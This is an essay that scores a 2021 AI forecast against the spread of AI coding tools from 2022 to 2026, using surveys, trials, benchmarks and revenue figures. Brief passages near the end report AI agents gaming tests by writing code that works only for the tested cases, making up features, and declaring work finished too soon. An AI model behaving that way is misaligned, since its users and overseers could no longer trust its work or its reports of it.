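# "What 2026 Looks Like" on AI coding, scored against Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code

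## What the 2021 story says about software work, and how to score it

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* is a forecast about artificial intelligence, written as a year-by-year story from 2022 to 2026. It appeared on the forum LessWrong in August 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model and ChatGPT was more than a year away. Kokotajlo worked at the time for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how advanced AI could go badly wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him for its policy team a year later. He broke with the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, *AI 2027*.

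Kokotajlo wrote the story for the Vignettes Workshop, an online event that he and Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts held on 25 and 26 June 2021. A vignette is a short, detailed story of how the future might go. Kokotajlo's announcement, *Vignettes workshop* (2021), asked participants to write plausible future histories, critique the implausible parts of one another's, then revise and repeat. For his own, he wrote 2022 first, took that year as given when he wrote 2023, and continued year by year. He thought most stories start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, and he wanted to work forward in time instead. The drawback is that earlier years constrain later ones. Having decided that most AI apps fail in 2023, for example, he could hardly have them all succeed in 2024. He also admitted that he had to "make a bunch of stuff up" to get the detail he wanted, and he expected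 the real world to diverge quickly from the story.

Kokotajlo never writes in the story that programmers will come to rely on AI. That is odd, because GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share much of the world's software, opened a preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021, three days after the workshop ended and about five weeks before the story came out. Copilot began as a code-completion tool that suggested the next lines while a person typed. It ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code.

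The story comes closest to software work in a passage about 2022 that describes what Kokotajlo calls prompt programming bureaucracies. A bureaucracy is code that combines several calls to a language model, each of which does one job. Kokotajlo told Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that people would now call these agent frameworks. He gives two examples, which people in 2022 still only dream about. The "smart buyer" skill takes an order for a USB stick, searches the web, perhaps compares prices and reviews, and pays. It is a small bureaucracy inside a bigger one, which takes the user's command and selects which skill to start. The "web dev" skill builds a personal website of the kind professors have, using files the user provides. That is software work, but the customer just wants a website and never sees the code. The story doesn't describe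 a working programmer maintaining a large codebase.

### Seven claims

Most of what Kokotajlo wrote about apps and assistants is general enough to cover coding tools. Seven claims are relevant to these tools, and six of them come from the story itself.

1. 2022: Apps of the bureaucracy kind exist, but they "aren't really that useful yet".
2. 2023: Venture money flows into startups, and "most of these apps don't actually work yet". Some do, which is enough to motivate the rest.
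3. 2024: Some of the failed apps start working. Systems that write notes to themselves between steps still get distracted and wander into gibberish, and for most tasks it is "not yet possible to get it to do OK all the time".
4. 2025: Size stops being the exciting thing. Progress comes from "making them run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs", and from reinforcement learning, which means training by rewarding good outcomes, on the whole bureaucracy at once. The showpiece is Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, which AIs now play as well as human experts.
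5. 2026: The technology from Diplomacy makes assistants "finally work for various serious economic tasks".
6. Comment of 7 August 2021: In the short term, AI will probably create more programming jobs than it destroys.
7. 2026: The losers include "various kinds of workers whose jobs were automated away", yet growth in world GDP has not sped up.

Only claim 6 explicitly mentions programmers. The others take some care to score against Copilot or its successors. Claim 5 is so loose that a single success in customer service or law would arguably satisfy it. It is more precise when applied to coding, mainly because of the word "finally". If coding assistants were already doing serious work in 2024, Kokotajlo predicted it too late, which is also an error in a story with dates. The parts of claim 4 should be scored separately, since it could be right about longer runs and whole-system training but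 wrong about games as the training ground. Claims 6 and 7 are compatible if the workers who lose out in 2026 are mostly not programmers.

### What people wrote about code in 2021

Kokotajlo was more direct about coding in the comments below the story. On 11 August he made a point about training methods, citing Codex and Copilot as proof of the effects of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a narrower purpose). This fits the story's line that developers "typically" fine-tune the models of 2022 to answer questions or hold a conversation. On 8 August he had also warned that the story was too imprecise to score. In a comment after ChatGPT's release, he conceded that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than the ones the public got.

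Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who had just helped release a benchmark for code generation, replied to the story with his own list of predictions, which were more concrete about code. He said the list took half an hour and was mostly for fun. For 2022 he expected several rivals to Codex, and research models that use browsers, the mathematics program Mathematica and terminals. A terminal is a text window for running commands, so a model that can use one can run code as well as write it. For 2023 he expected models to become distinctly useful for making decisions step by step in interactive settings, and programmers to sour on AI.

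The souring is hard to find in early reactions to Copilot. *AI in software programming* sorted 16,130 tweets by 10,301 programmers into six kinds of emotional response: challenge, achievement, loss, deterrence, scepticism and apathy. Negative feelings gave way to more positive ones once programmers focused on what the tool could do. But people who tweet about a new tool are not a representative sample of programmers, and Hendrycks was forecasting a reaction to the threat of lower demand for labour, which early Copilot hardly posed.

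Few programmers saw Codex as a threat. In OpenAI's own tests, it gave the right answer 29% of the time. *The Codex Skeptic FAQ*, a LessWrong post from Codex's early days, begins by noting that most of the writer's programmer friends expected no effect on their day jobs anytime soon. The writer disagreed, arguing that code generation was already useful, for instance when working with an unfamiliar programming interface, and that it would raise programmers' output long before it replaced them. Kokotajlo's story has no prediction quite like this, though someone in the same small community was willing to make one.

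The best case for the sceptics came up in a LessWrong discussion of GPT-J-6B, a free language model that had turned out to be surprisingly good at code. One commenter predicted with confidence that Codex would not make programmers even ten times more productive. Most of the job, on this account, is maintenance: subtle bugs, odd interactions between systems, requirements that change. A tool that is 99% accurate may still not be good enough there, because a person has to check everything it does. The commenter appealed to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If a tool makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

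1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If writing new code takes 30% of a programmer's week (an illustrative figure), even a tool that writes it instantly speeds up the week by a factor of only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. A tenfold gain requires a tool that takes over at least 90% of the work, including maintenance and review. The argument is sound, but it would stop applying if the tool started doing the maintenance too. Another reader in the same discussion imagined software along those lines, in which a language model guides a search for functions that pass a set of tests, and thought it might evolve over the next ten to twenty years.

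### A rubric for a story that resists scoring

Despite Kokotajlo's warning, Jonny Spicer (2025) scored the story in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*. He took everything he could reasonably call a meaningful prediction from the story's account of 2022 to 2024 and graded each one for correctness and difficulty. He borrowed the scheme from Arb, a research group that had used it to grade famous futurists. Correctness is 0 for unambiguously wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 for unambiguously right. Difficulty is 1 for something already generally known, 2 for expert consensus, 3 for speculative but on trend, 4 for above trend or oddly detailed, and 5 for prescient, with no trend to go on. He multiplies the two to get a score he calls smartness, which can reach 10.

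Spicer found 35 predictions. For 2022 he marked seven right, one partly right and one wrong. For 2023 the figures were five, four and one, and for 2024 they were seven, four and five. The totals are 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. (He printed 8 partly right and 6 wrong, an adding error that a reader pointed out.) He reports an average correctness of 1.43, but his rows give 1.34. Either way, the result is good for a story its author never meant as a list of predictions. The share of fully right predictions falls from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect from a method that builds each year on the last. Claims 4, 5 and 7 concern years after those Spicer covered.

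These marks are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional quick search. He changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, a forecaster at Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, who did not check them all. None of the predictions Spicer quotes is about coding, though he does quote the sentences behind claim 3, on notes-to-self and unreliable bureaucracies, as examples that a language model missed when he asked it to extract predictions from the story. His overall impression was that Kokotajlo did better on technical matters than on social effects and, if anything, underestimated what the models would be able to do.

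Difficulty depends only on what people knew in August 2021, so a scorer can settle it before looking at any later evidence. For the seven claims, reasonable marks would be these:

| Claim | Difficulty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Apps of 2022 are not very useful | 2 | Most programmers expected little from the early tools |
| 2. Most apps of 2023 fail, some work | 3 | A funding boom was likely but not certain |
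| 3. Some apps start working in 2024, but chains of notes drift off course | 4 | This is an oddly specific way to fail |
| 4. Longer runs and whole-system training in 2025 | 4 | The trend in 2021 was towards bigger models |
| 5. Assistants do serious work in 2026 | 3 | Many hoped for this, but few gave a date |
| 6. More programming jobs in the short term | 2 | Earlier programming tools had not shrunk the trade |
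| 7. Some jobs go, world growth stays the same | 2 | Kokotajlo himself compares it to the Internet |

Most of these scores could arguably be a point lower. Kokotajlo later recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic found the story about right when it came out. If their view counts as "expert consensus", not much in the story was difficult to predict.

On a narrow reading, Claim 1 is right and gets a 2, because nobody in 2022 could trust a chain of language model calls to do their shopping. But Kokotajlo wrote "bureaucracies/apps", and Copilot was an app. If it counts, and if enough programmers found it useful that year, the claim drops to a 1. The narrow reading seems better, because the sentence closes a passage about assistants that shop and build websites, and because Copilot's one-shot suggestions were not a bureaucracy in his sense. That gives 2 × 2 = 4 out of a possible 10,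 a modest score because the claim was a safe one. On the wider reading it would score 2.

### Whether the silence is a miss

The rubric applies to sentences, so it can't score what Kokotajlo left out. There is a decent case for ignoring the omission. A story that covers five years in a few thousand words has to leave out nearly everything. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) lists goals for this kind of writing such as checking that abstract views have a plausible concrete version and building better intuitions, but not cataloguing future products. Programming is also a serious economic task, so claim 5 covers it without naming it. Kokotajlo also answered critics with hindsight in advance, by challenging them to produce an equally detailed and more accurate vignette that they wrote in 2021.

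Kokotajlo did name specific areas. He chose shopping, personal websites, Diplomacy and video games, when none of these had an AI product comparable to Copilot. His comment of 11 August shows that he knew about Copilot. He could also have easily added a sentence on programmers later, since the published text contains bracketed edits, including a correction about the size of the chatbot market, which he learned about the day after posting. Hendrycks included rivals to Codex in a list he wrote in half an hour. That list isn't a vignette, so it doesn't meet Kokotajlo's challenge, but another writer in the same circle did include coding in a vignette, in which Google announces a model that produces complete, simple web software from a plain description.

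The gap is more serious because writing and debugging software is a large part of AI research. In the note he added after ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo explained that the story was meant to continue into an AI takeover in 2027. He asked readers to name any ability crucial for speeding up AI research that the story did not already show, at least in a weak form. Software work is a fairly good answer. In the story's 2025, human experts think up new bureaucracy designs and try them out one by one. AI does help to design chips in the story's 2024, so the story includes AI speeding up its own development, but through hardware. When a reader of Spicer's evaluation asked in 2025 what he would change about the last two years of the story, Kokotajlo's main answer was less emphasis on video games, and he did not mention code.

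It is probably fairest to leave Kokotajlo's correctness marks alone, since he wrote nothing false about programmers. If coding tools bear out his general claims, he earns points for those claims but not for knowing that coding was the place to look.

Spicer tried to take every prediction in the years he covered, but anyone who picks seven in December 2026 already knows how Cursor and Claude Code turned out, and that knowledge can bias the score in either direction. Applying Kokotajlo's loose sentence about assistants to coding, the field where assistants are easiest to find, favors him. Grading him on a subject he did not choose, while leaving out the chatbots he wrote far more about, counts against him, as does including a remark about jobs from a comment thread. Fixing the difficulty marks in advance slightly reduces the bias in his favor but does nothing about the bias against him. Seven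 claims that depend on one another are also too few for an average to mean much, so a separate mark for each, with its reason, is more informative than a total.

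## 2022 to 2024: code completion spreads while agents still fail

Between 2022 and 2024, well over a million programmers paid for AI coding tools, while systems built to do whole programming jobs alone mostly failed. Claims 1 to 3 describe the failures well. Whether they also describe the successes depends on whether Copilot counts as one of the "apps" in Kokotajlo's story.

### How code completion works

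While a programmer types, Copilot's editor extension sends code and comments to GitHub's servers, along with context from the open file and related files in the project. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' Now Generally Available at $10/Month* (2022), the model uses these to suggest a line or a whole function. The model, Codex, learned from English as well as code, so a programmer can request a function by describing it in a comment. Petri's *GitHub Copilot AI Coding Assistant Launches with a $10/Month Subscription Fee* notes that the programmer can accept, reject or edit the result.

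Code completion can save time even when most suggestions are wrong. If reading a suggestion takes two seconds and a good one saves twenty, the tool saves time overall as long as more than one suggestion in ten is good. Checking can take much longer than two seconds, however. *Examining Computer-Science Students’ Metacognitive Beliefs and Reported Practices in Verifying AI-Generated Code* cites usability studies in which the effort of understanding, editing and validating suggestions could offset the time saved. Still, the programmer usually knows what the next line should do and can dismiss a bad suggestion by continuing to type.

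Errors matter much more in a long chain of steps. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and nothing corrects errors along the way, the whole chain succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Ten steps at 90% each succeed 35% of the time, and a hundred steps at 99% each succeed 37% of the time. *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines*, a 2022 post, describes an experiment of this kind from a talk by Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. When researchers asked a model for longer and longer programs that did essentially the same thing, the pass rate fell exponentially. Kaplan thought the remedy was probably to do what people do, which is to write bad code until it works. The formula would then no longer apply, because the system could correct its own errors.

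The same post gives the writer's impression that people used Copilot every day even though it rarely produced the right line straight away. Kokotajlo already had most of the reasoning needed to expect this. In its passage on 2024, *What 2026 looks like* compares a single pass through a model to "a snap judgment based on loads of experience". A code completion is a short series of such judgments, which an expert can check and reject. But Kokotajlo used the comparison to explain why models were still poor agents, and he never considered in the story that programmers might pay for the snap judgments themselves.

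### Copilot and Cursor up to the end of 2024

GitHub opened Copilot to all individual developers on 21 June 2022, at $10 a month. GitHub (2022) counted more than 1.2 million developers in the free preview over the previous year. In October 2023, Microsoft told investors that Copilot had over 1 million paid users and more than 37,000 organizations subscribed to the business version. By January 2024 it had 1.3 million paid subscribers and more than 50,000 organizations, and in April Microsoft reported 1.8 million subscribers. In July Microsoft gave only a count of organizations, 77,000. GitHub added a free tier in December 2024, so later user totals are not comparable with these subscriber counts.

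Anysphere, a startup that four students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded in 2022, released Cursor in 2023. Copilot was an add-on for existing editors, whereas Anysphere took the open-source code of Microsoft's editor, VS Code, and rebuilt it around a language model. A programmer could ask questions about a whole project, or select a block of code and describe a change in plain English. Cursor answered questions about a project by searching the code for relevant passages and passing them to the model, which brings it a little closer than Copilot to Kokotajlo's idea of a model inside a larger system. OpenAI's startup fund led an $8 million investment in October 2023, and Anysphere raised another $60 million in August 2024.

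### How much code came from AI

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large annual survey. In 2023, 44% of respondents said they were using AI tools in their development work, and in 2024, 62% did. The share with a favourable view of the tools fell from 77% to 72%, but the surveys show little other sign of the souring that "What 2026 Looks Like" predicted for 2023. The respondents are volunteers, though, and someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as someone who accepts suggestions all day.

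Daniotti and three co-authors (2026), writing in *Science*, measured the code instead. They trained a classifier to tell AI-written Python functions (blocks of code that do one job) from human ones. The human examples were mostly functions from 2018, before capable code models existed. For each one, they had one language model describe the function in English and a second write a new function from the description, so that the human and AI versions did much the same thing. A third model, GraphCodeBERT, turned each function into a list of numbers based on its text, its comments and the way data moves between its variables, and the classifier learned to separate the two groups using these numbers. Given one human-written and one AI-written function it had not seen before, the classifier would rank the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

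Daniotti's team then ran the classifier on 5 million functions from about 160,000 GitHub users. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new functions in the United States. The American share in 2022 was about 5%, according to *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary from the researchers' institute, the Complexity Science Hub. The figures for late 2024 were 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. All of these figures come from open-source Python, and they don't measure the code's quality or identify the tool that produced it. Some of the AI-written code was probably pasted from ChatGPT.

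GitHub announced in June 2022 that Copilot was writing nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python, but it counted only files where Copilot was switched on. Daniotti's team counted functions written by users and non-users alike, so their 5% is the better guide to how programmers in general worked in 2022. *Developers and generative AI* also cites an earlier study of GitHub code that programmers had labelled as AI-generated. Most of that code was short and fairly simple.

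### What the experiments measured

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, reported a randomized trial from May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release. They hired 95 freelance programmers and gave 45 of them Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that passed twelve automated tests, and they were paid more for finishing faster. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

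This is a large effect on a task that suits the tool. A toy web server is small and self-contained, and the public code Codex trained on contains many similar programs. Participants did not have to understand a colleague's old code or maintain the new code afterwards. The averages also leave out the 25 people who did not finish, and the researchers did not assess code quality beyond the tests. Microsoft nevertheless told investors in October 2023 that Copilot was raising productivity "by up to 55%", a figure that presumably came from this trial. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a smaller gain of about 21% from a trial with Google engineers, who worked on a task closer to their normal jobs.

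*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary work instead of a set task. Three companies gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers or to teams in random order, and the study counted the pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) each developer completed per week.

| Company | Developers | Trial period | Change in pull requests | Standard error |
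|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | +54.0% | 42.6 |
| Combined | | | +26.1% | 10.3 |

Many developers never tried Copilot, and those who did may have differed from the rest to begin with. Cui and colleagues therefore used the random offer of access to estimate Copilot's effect on developers who adopted it because of the offer. They then combined the companies' estimates, weighting each by 1/*s*², where *s* is its standard error. Microsoft gets about 64% of the weight and is the only company with a statistically significant result on its own. The combined estimate has a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Accenture also abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs hit 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate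 was negative and very noisy, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

Pull request counts don't measure how big or useful each change is, or whether the code lasts. The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a somewhat larger share of the changes, while at Accenture the proportion of successful builds (attempts to turn the code into a running program) fell by about 17%. Less experienced developers gained more at Microsoft, but Daniotti's team found that on GitHub only experienced users became more active as they used more AI. The team links a rise in AI use from zero to 29% of a person's code with just 3.6% more commits (saved changes), which it thinks is an underestimate because of errors in detecting AI code. All these results concern tools that mostly completed code or answered questions, so they are weak evidence of what later agents could do.

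Few developers at Microsoft wanted Copilot at first, which may be the most telling detail for claim 1. In the first two weeks of the trial, in September 2022, only 8.5% of invited developers signed up. Some probably missed the email, since two reminders in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5% within two weeks. ChatGPT had come out since the trial began, and by April so many developers in the control group were asking for Copilot that Microsoft ended the trial early.

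Programmers who tweeted about the early tools were divided. *The Fine Balance Between Helping With Your Job and Taking It* (de Souza, Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues, 2024) examines several hundred of the most popular tweets, posted up to November 2022, about Copilot and Tabnine, a completion tool from 2018. Many people were amazed by the suggestions. Others warned about wrong or insecure code, and one felt relieved after uninstalling the tool. Popular tweets tend to be strongly worded, so this sample can't show how common either view was.

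The score for claim 1 stays at **2 × 2 = 4** because Copilot was not a bureaucracy. Even if Copilot counts as an app, the claim is a near miss, since most programmers were not using it in 2022.

### The first agents

In the story, the apps of 2023 combine language models with "prompt programming libraries", meaning ready-made code for linking model calls. LangChain, the best-known such library, was released in October 2022. AutoGPT, a free program in which GPT-4 wrote a to-do list and worked through it, followed in March 2023. It drew a great deal of attention, but users soon found that it tended to repeat the same steps.

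In October 2023, Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench, a test of such systems built from 2,294 real problems reported on GitHub in twelve Python projects. A system receives the problem report and the project's code and has to produce a fix that passes tests it has not seen. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, fixed 1.96% of the problems, and only 4.8% when it was told which files to edit.

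Claim 2 also requires venture money, and there was plenty. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in generative AI at $25.2 billion for 2023, about eight times the figure for 2022. Collier credits the story with predicting that year's growing hype and revenue. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the new apps worked, so the evidence for "most of these apps don't actually work yet" is the agents' poor results. Cursor is a fair example of an app that did work. If "app" is defined as narrowly as in claim 1, the prediction scores 2 for correctness and **2 × 3 = 6** overall. If Copilot and its rivals also count, the overall score falls to 3, because the popular coding products of 2023 were completion and chat tools that mostly did the modest job people bought them for.

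In March 2024 the startup Cognition announced Devin, which it described as the first AI software engineer. Devin had its own terminal, editor and web browser, and could plan a job, write the code, run it and respond to errors. Cognition tested it on a random quarter of SWE-bench, where it fixed 79 of 570 problems, or 13.9%, without being told which files to edit. This was about seven times the earlier record under those conditions. In October, Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of a set of 500 problems, but human reviewers had removed unclear or unfair cases from that set, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

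Cognition put Devin on general sale in December 2024 for $500 a month. Three researchers at the AI lab Answer.AI gave it 20 tasks and reported in January 2025 that it had succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, with 3 unclear outcomes. They couldn't predict which tasks it would complete. In one case, Devin spent more than a day trying to deploy software in a way the hosting service did not support, and made up features while doing so.

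This is close to what Kokotajlo predicted for 2024, that it would be easy to get a bureaucracy to do "some pretty impressive stuff" but hard to get one to do most tasks reliably. Devin looked impressive in its launch videos but was unreliable in use. Kokotajlo also correctly predicted that some things that had failed in 2023 would begin to work. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, later described the AIs of 2024 as able to turn simple requests into working code, a fairly modest ability.

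Kokotajlo's wording was off in places. The agents of 2024 typically failed by writing readable code that did the wrong thing, and rarely ended in gibberish. A bigger problem is his sentence about notes-to-self, which said that even fine-tuning would not make a model's "stream of consciousness" work nearly as well as people hoped. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before answering, and it did far better than earlier models in mathematics and programming contests. That could justify a 1, but a 2 seems fairer for coding because the passage is mainly about reliability, and long reasoning had not yet made agents dependable on real projects by December. With a difficulty of 4, claim 3 gets **2 × 4 = 8**.

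## 2025 and 2026: coding agents become the first assistants that work

In January 2025, Devin still failed most of the tasks testers gave it. By November, customers were paying for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at a rate of a billion dollars a year. Kokotajlo had predicted much of how this would happen, but he expected AIs to learn the necessary skills from board games.

### One task, step by step

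A coding agent combines a language model running in a loop with a scaffold, which is ordinary software that lets the model act on a computer. Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code that the export button on a sales page leaves out the last row of the table. The scaffold sends the model this request, a list of available tools and usually a file of standing instructions about the project. Because the model cannot open files itself, it writes a structured request, such as a search for the word "export". The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the conversation. The model then requests the files that look relevant.

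Suppose the model finds code that stops one row too early. It specifies the text to replace and the new text, the scaffold changes the file, and the model issues a command to run the project's tests. One test fails because another page relied on the old behaviour. The model receives the error message, edits that page too, and runs the tests again. When all the tests pass, the agent writes a summary and opens a pull request for a person to review.

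The tests change the arithmetic of long chains, in which a hundred uncorrected steps at 99% each succeed only 37% of the time. If the agent finds and repairs a share *c* of its errors, the chance of finishing *n* steps correctly rises from *p*ⁿ to

(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors completes the same hundred steps about 90% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and the figures are illustrative, but they show why a modest ability to recover matters so much.

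Most parts of Kokotajlo's prompt programming bureaucracy have a counterpart here:

| In the 2021 story | In Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Code that combines several model calls | The scaffold, which calls the model again after every step |
| A separate call for each job | Usually one model that searches, edits and tests in turn |
| An outer bureaucracy that selects a skill | The model itself, which picks the next tool |
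| Notes to self | Written reasoning, to-do lists and summaries of earlier work |
| Smaller bureaucracies inside bigger ones | Subagents, which take on part of a job and report back |

In the story, human experts design the bureaucracy and give each call its role. The main difference in a typical coding agent is that people write a fairly simple loop and the model determines the order of the steps.

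Work on very large jobs has returned to something closer to the original idea. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Some copies had ongoing jobs, such as removing duplicated code or maintaining the documentation. On her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the testing group METR, imagined a more elaborate system in which manager AIs divide up a project and workers keep good enough records that no one needs to understand the whole. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

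### Training on tests instead of Diplomacy

Kokotajlo told Collier in 2026 that the story's route to capable agents, through the game Diplomacy, was "totally wrong". He had expected developers to combine the game-playing systems of the 2010s with language models by having the models play games. Developers did combine the two, but through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and web research problems.

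An AI that played Diplomacy well arrived three years earlier than the story predicted. Meta's Cicero, announced in November 2022, finished in the top 10% of players who played more than one game in an anonymous online league. Kokotajlo thinks this was "kind of cheating", because opponents who knew it was an AI might have talked it into giving up its position. Cicero did not become a general assistant, and the first agents with large sales came from elsewhere.

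Code suits reinforcement learning because tests provide a cheap, automatic reward. A lab can take a project with a known bug, add tests that fail until someone fixes it, and let a model try many times. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published one version of the method in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ, for example 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. Its score relative to the group is

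*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model has no difference to learn from, so the problems can't be too easy or too hard.

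R1 mostly learned from problems it could answer in a single response. For an agent, the reward can cover the whole run, including which files it opened and how it reacted to errors. OpenAI trained codex-1, the model behind the coding agent it released in May 2025, on real programming tasks in which it could run tests repeatedly until they passed. Cursor similarly trained Composer, released that October, with the search and editing tools the model would later use for customers. Training on whole runs is close to the story's idea of training the whole bureaucracy at once.

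Games like Diplomacy also have rewards that are easy to check, since someone wins. But a lab that trains a model to win at Diplomacy has to hope that the skill transfers to other tasks, whereas a model that fixes real bugs is already close to being a product. Kokotajlo told Collier that processing images from video games is expensive, and that an assistant that plays along would bring in little extra revenue. He said he should have done more "napkin math" about the business side.

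Easy checks are also useful after training. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains that an agent can write its own tests and keep working until its program passes them, so it can usually recover from a bad decision along the way. But tests cover only part of what makes software good. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that worked only for the cases in the tests. Redwood Research found that the models' judgment was improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks.

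### Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot since 2025

All three products had agents by the spring of 2025. Cursor added an early version in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025. GitHub previewed an agent mode for Copilot that month, and in May it announced a background agent that opens a pull request after a programmer assigns it a problem on GitHub. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February and made it generally available in May. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes Anthropic's description of an agent that covers everything from planning to "committing code across production-scale codebases".

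Claude Code's run-rate revenue had passed $500 million by September 2025. According to the investment site InterCapital, it reached $1 billion in November and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Anthropic's total run-rate revenue was then $14 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), so Claude Code brought in a little under a fifth of it. A later report by the data firm PitchBook (2026) still used the $2.5 billion figure and added only that it was growing.

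Anthropic's total revenue has risen much further since. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). These totals also include chatbot subscriptions and sales to companies that build their own products on Claude, some of them coding tools, so they are a poor measure of Claude Code alone. Anthropic still owns Claude Code, and in October it applied to list its own shares on the Nasdaq (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

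Cursor grew almost as fast before SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, bought it. Its annualized revenue passed $500 million in June 2025 and $1 billion in November, and Bloomberg reported about $2 billion in March 2026. In April, SpaceX said it had the right to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it (Deccan Chronicle, *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race*, 2026). It chose to buy, and the deal closed in August. Cursor (2026) said it would use SpaceX's computing power to train stronger models, and that its product had gone from completing lines of code to "building AI teammates".

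Microsoft still owns Copilot and reported 4.7 million paid subscribers in January 2026, up from 1.8 million in April 2024. Those figures don't show how many subscribers use Copilot's agents.

InterCapital cites "independent" surveys in which Claude has between 42% and 54% of coding work at large companies, against about 21% for OpenAI, but the same numbers appear in surveys by Menlo Ventures, a major investor in Anthropic. The figures also include the use of Claude models through other companies' coding tools.

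Independent evidence suggests that agents spread quickly in 2025 but were far from universal. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 47% of respondents used AI tools every day, but only about 31% used agents. The share with a favourable view of AI tools fell from 72% in 2024 to 60%, and more people distrusted the tools' accuracy than trusted it. This looks a little like the decline in opinion that Hendrycks expected for 2023, though it came two years late and while use was rising.

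Romain Robbes and colleagues (2026) looked for traces that agents leave on GitHub, such as a line that names Claude as co-author of a change. They examined 129,134 projects and estimated that 16% to 23% had adopted a coding agent, when most of these products were only months old. Some agents leave no trace, and a trace doesn't show how much of a project the agent wrote. At Anthropic, an extreme case, Claude now writes 90% of Claude's code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

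### From bug fixes to whole programs

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how he moved Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs Copilot's agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of this with a team's support, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). That engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

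Both companies have a stake in the result, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and GitHub sells Copilot. But the programs exist and people use them, which wasn't true of most of Devin's early work. The more important limitation is that rewrites suit agents unusually well, because the old program already defines what the new one should do and the agent can compare the two as often as needed.

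Redwood Research had noticed this pattern early in the year. One of its researchers spent an hour or two writing instructions, set agents to work on two large software projects, and judged that they completed 3 to 12 months' worth of useful human work. The agents were particularly good at copying existing software, but their code was of low quality and they tended to declare the work finished too soon.

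METR measures progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. When Cotra made her forecasts in January 2026, the record was about five hours, and her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. She then raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

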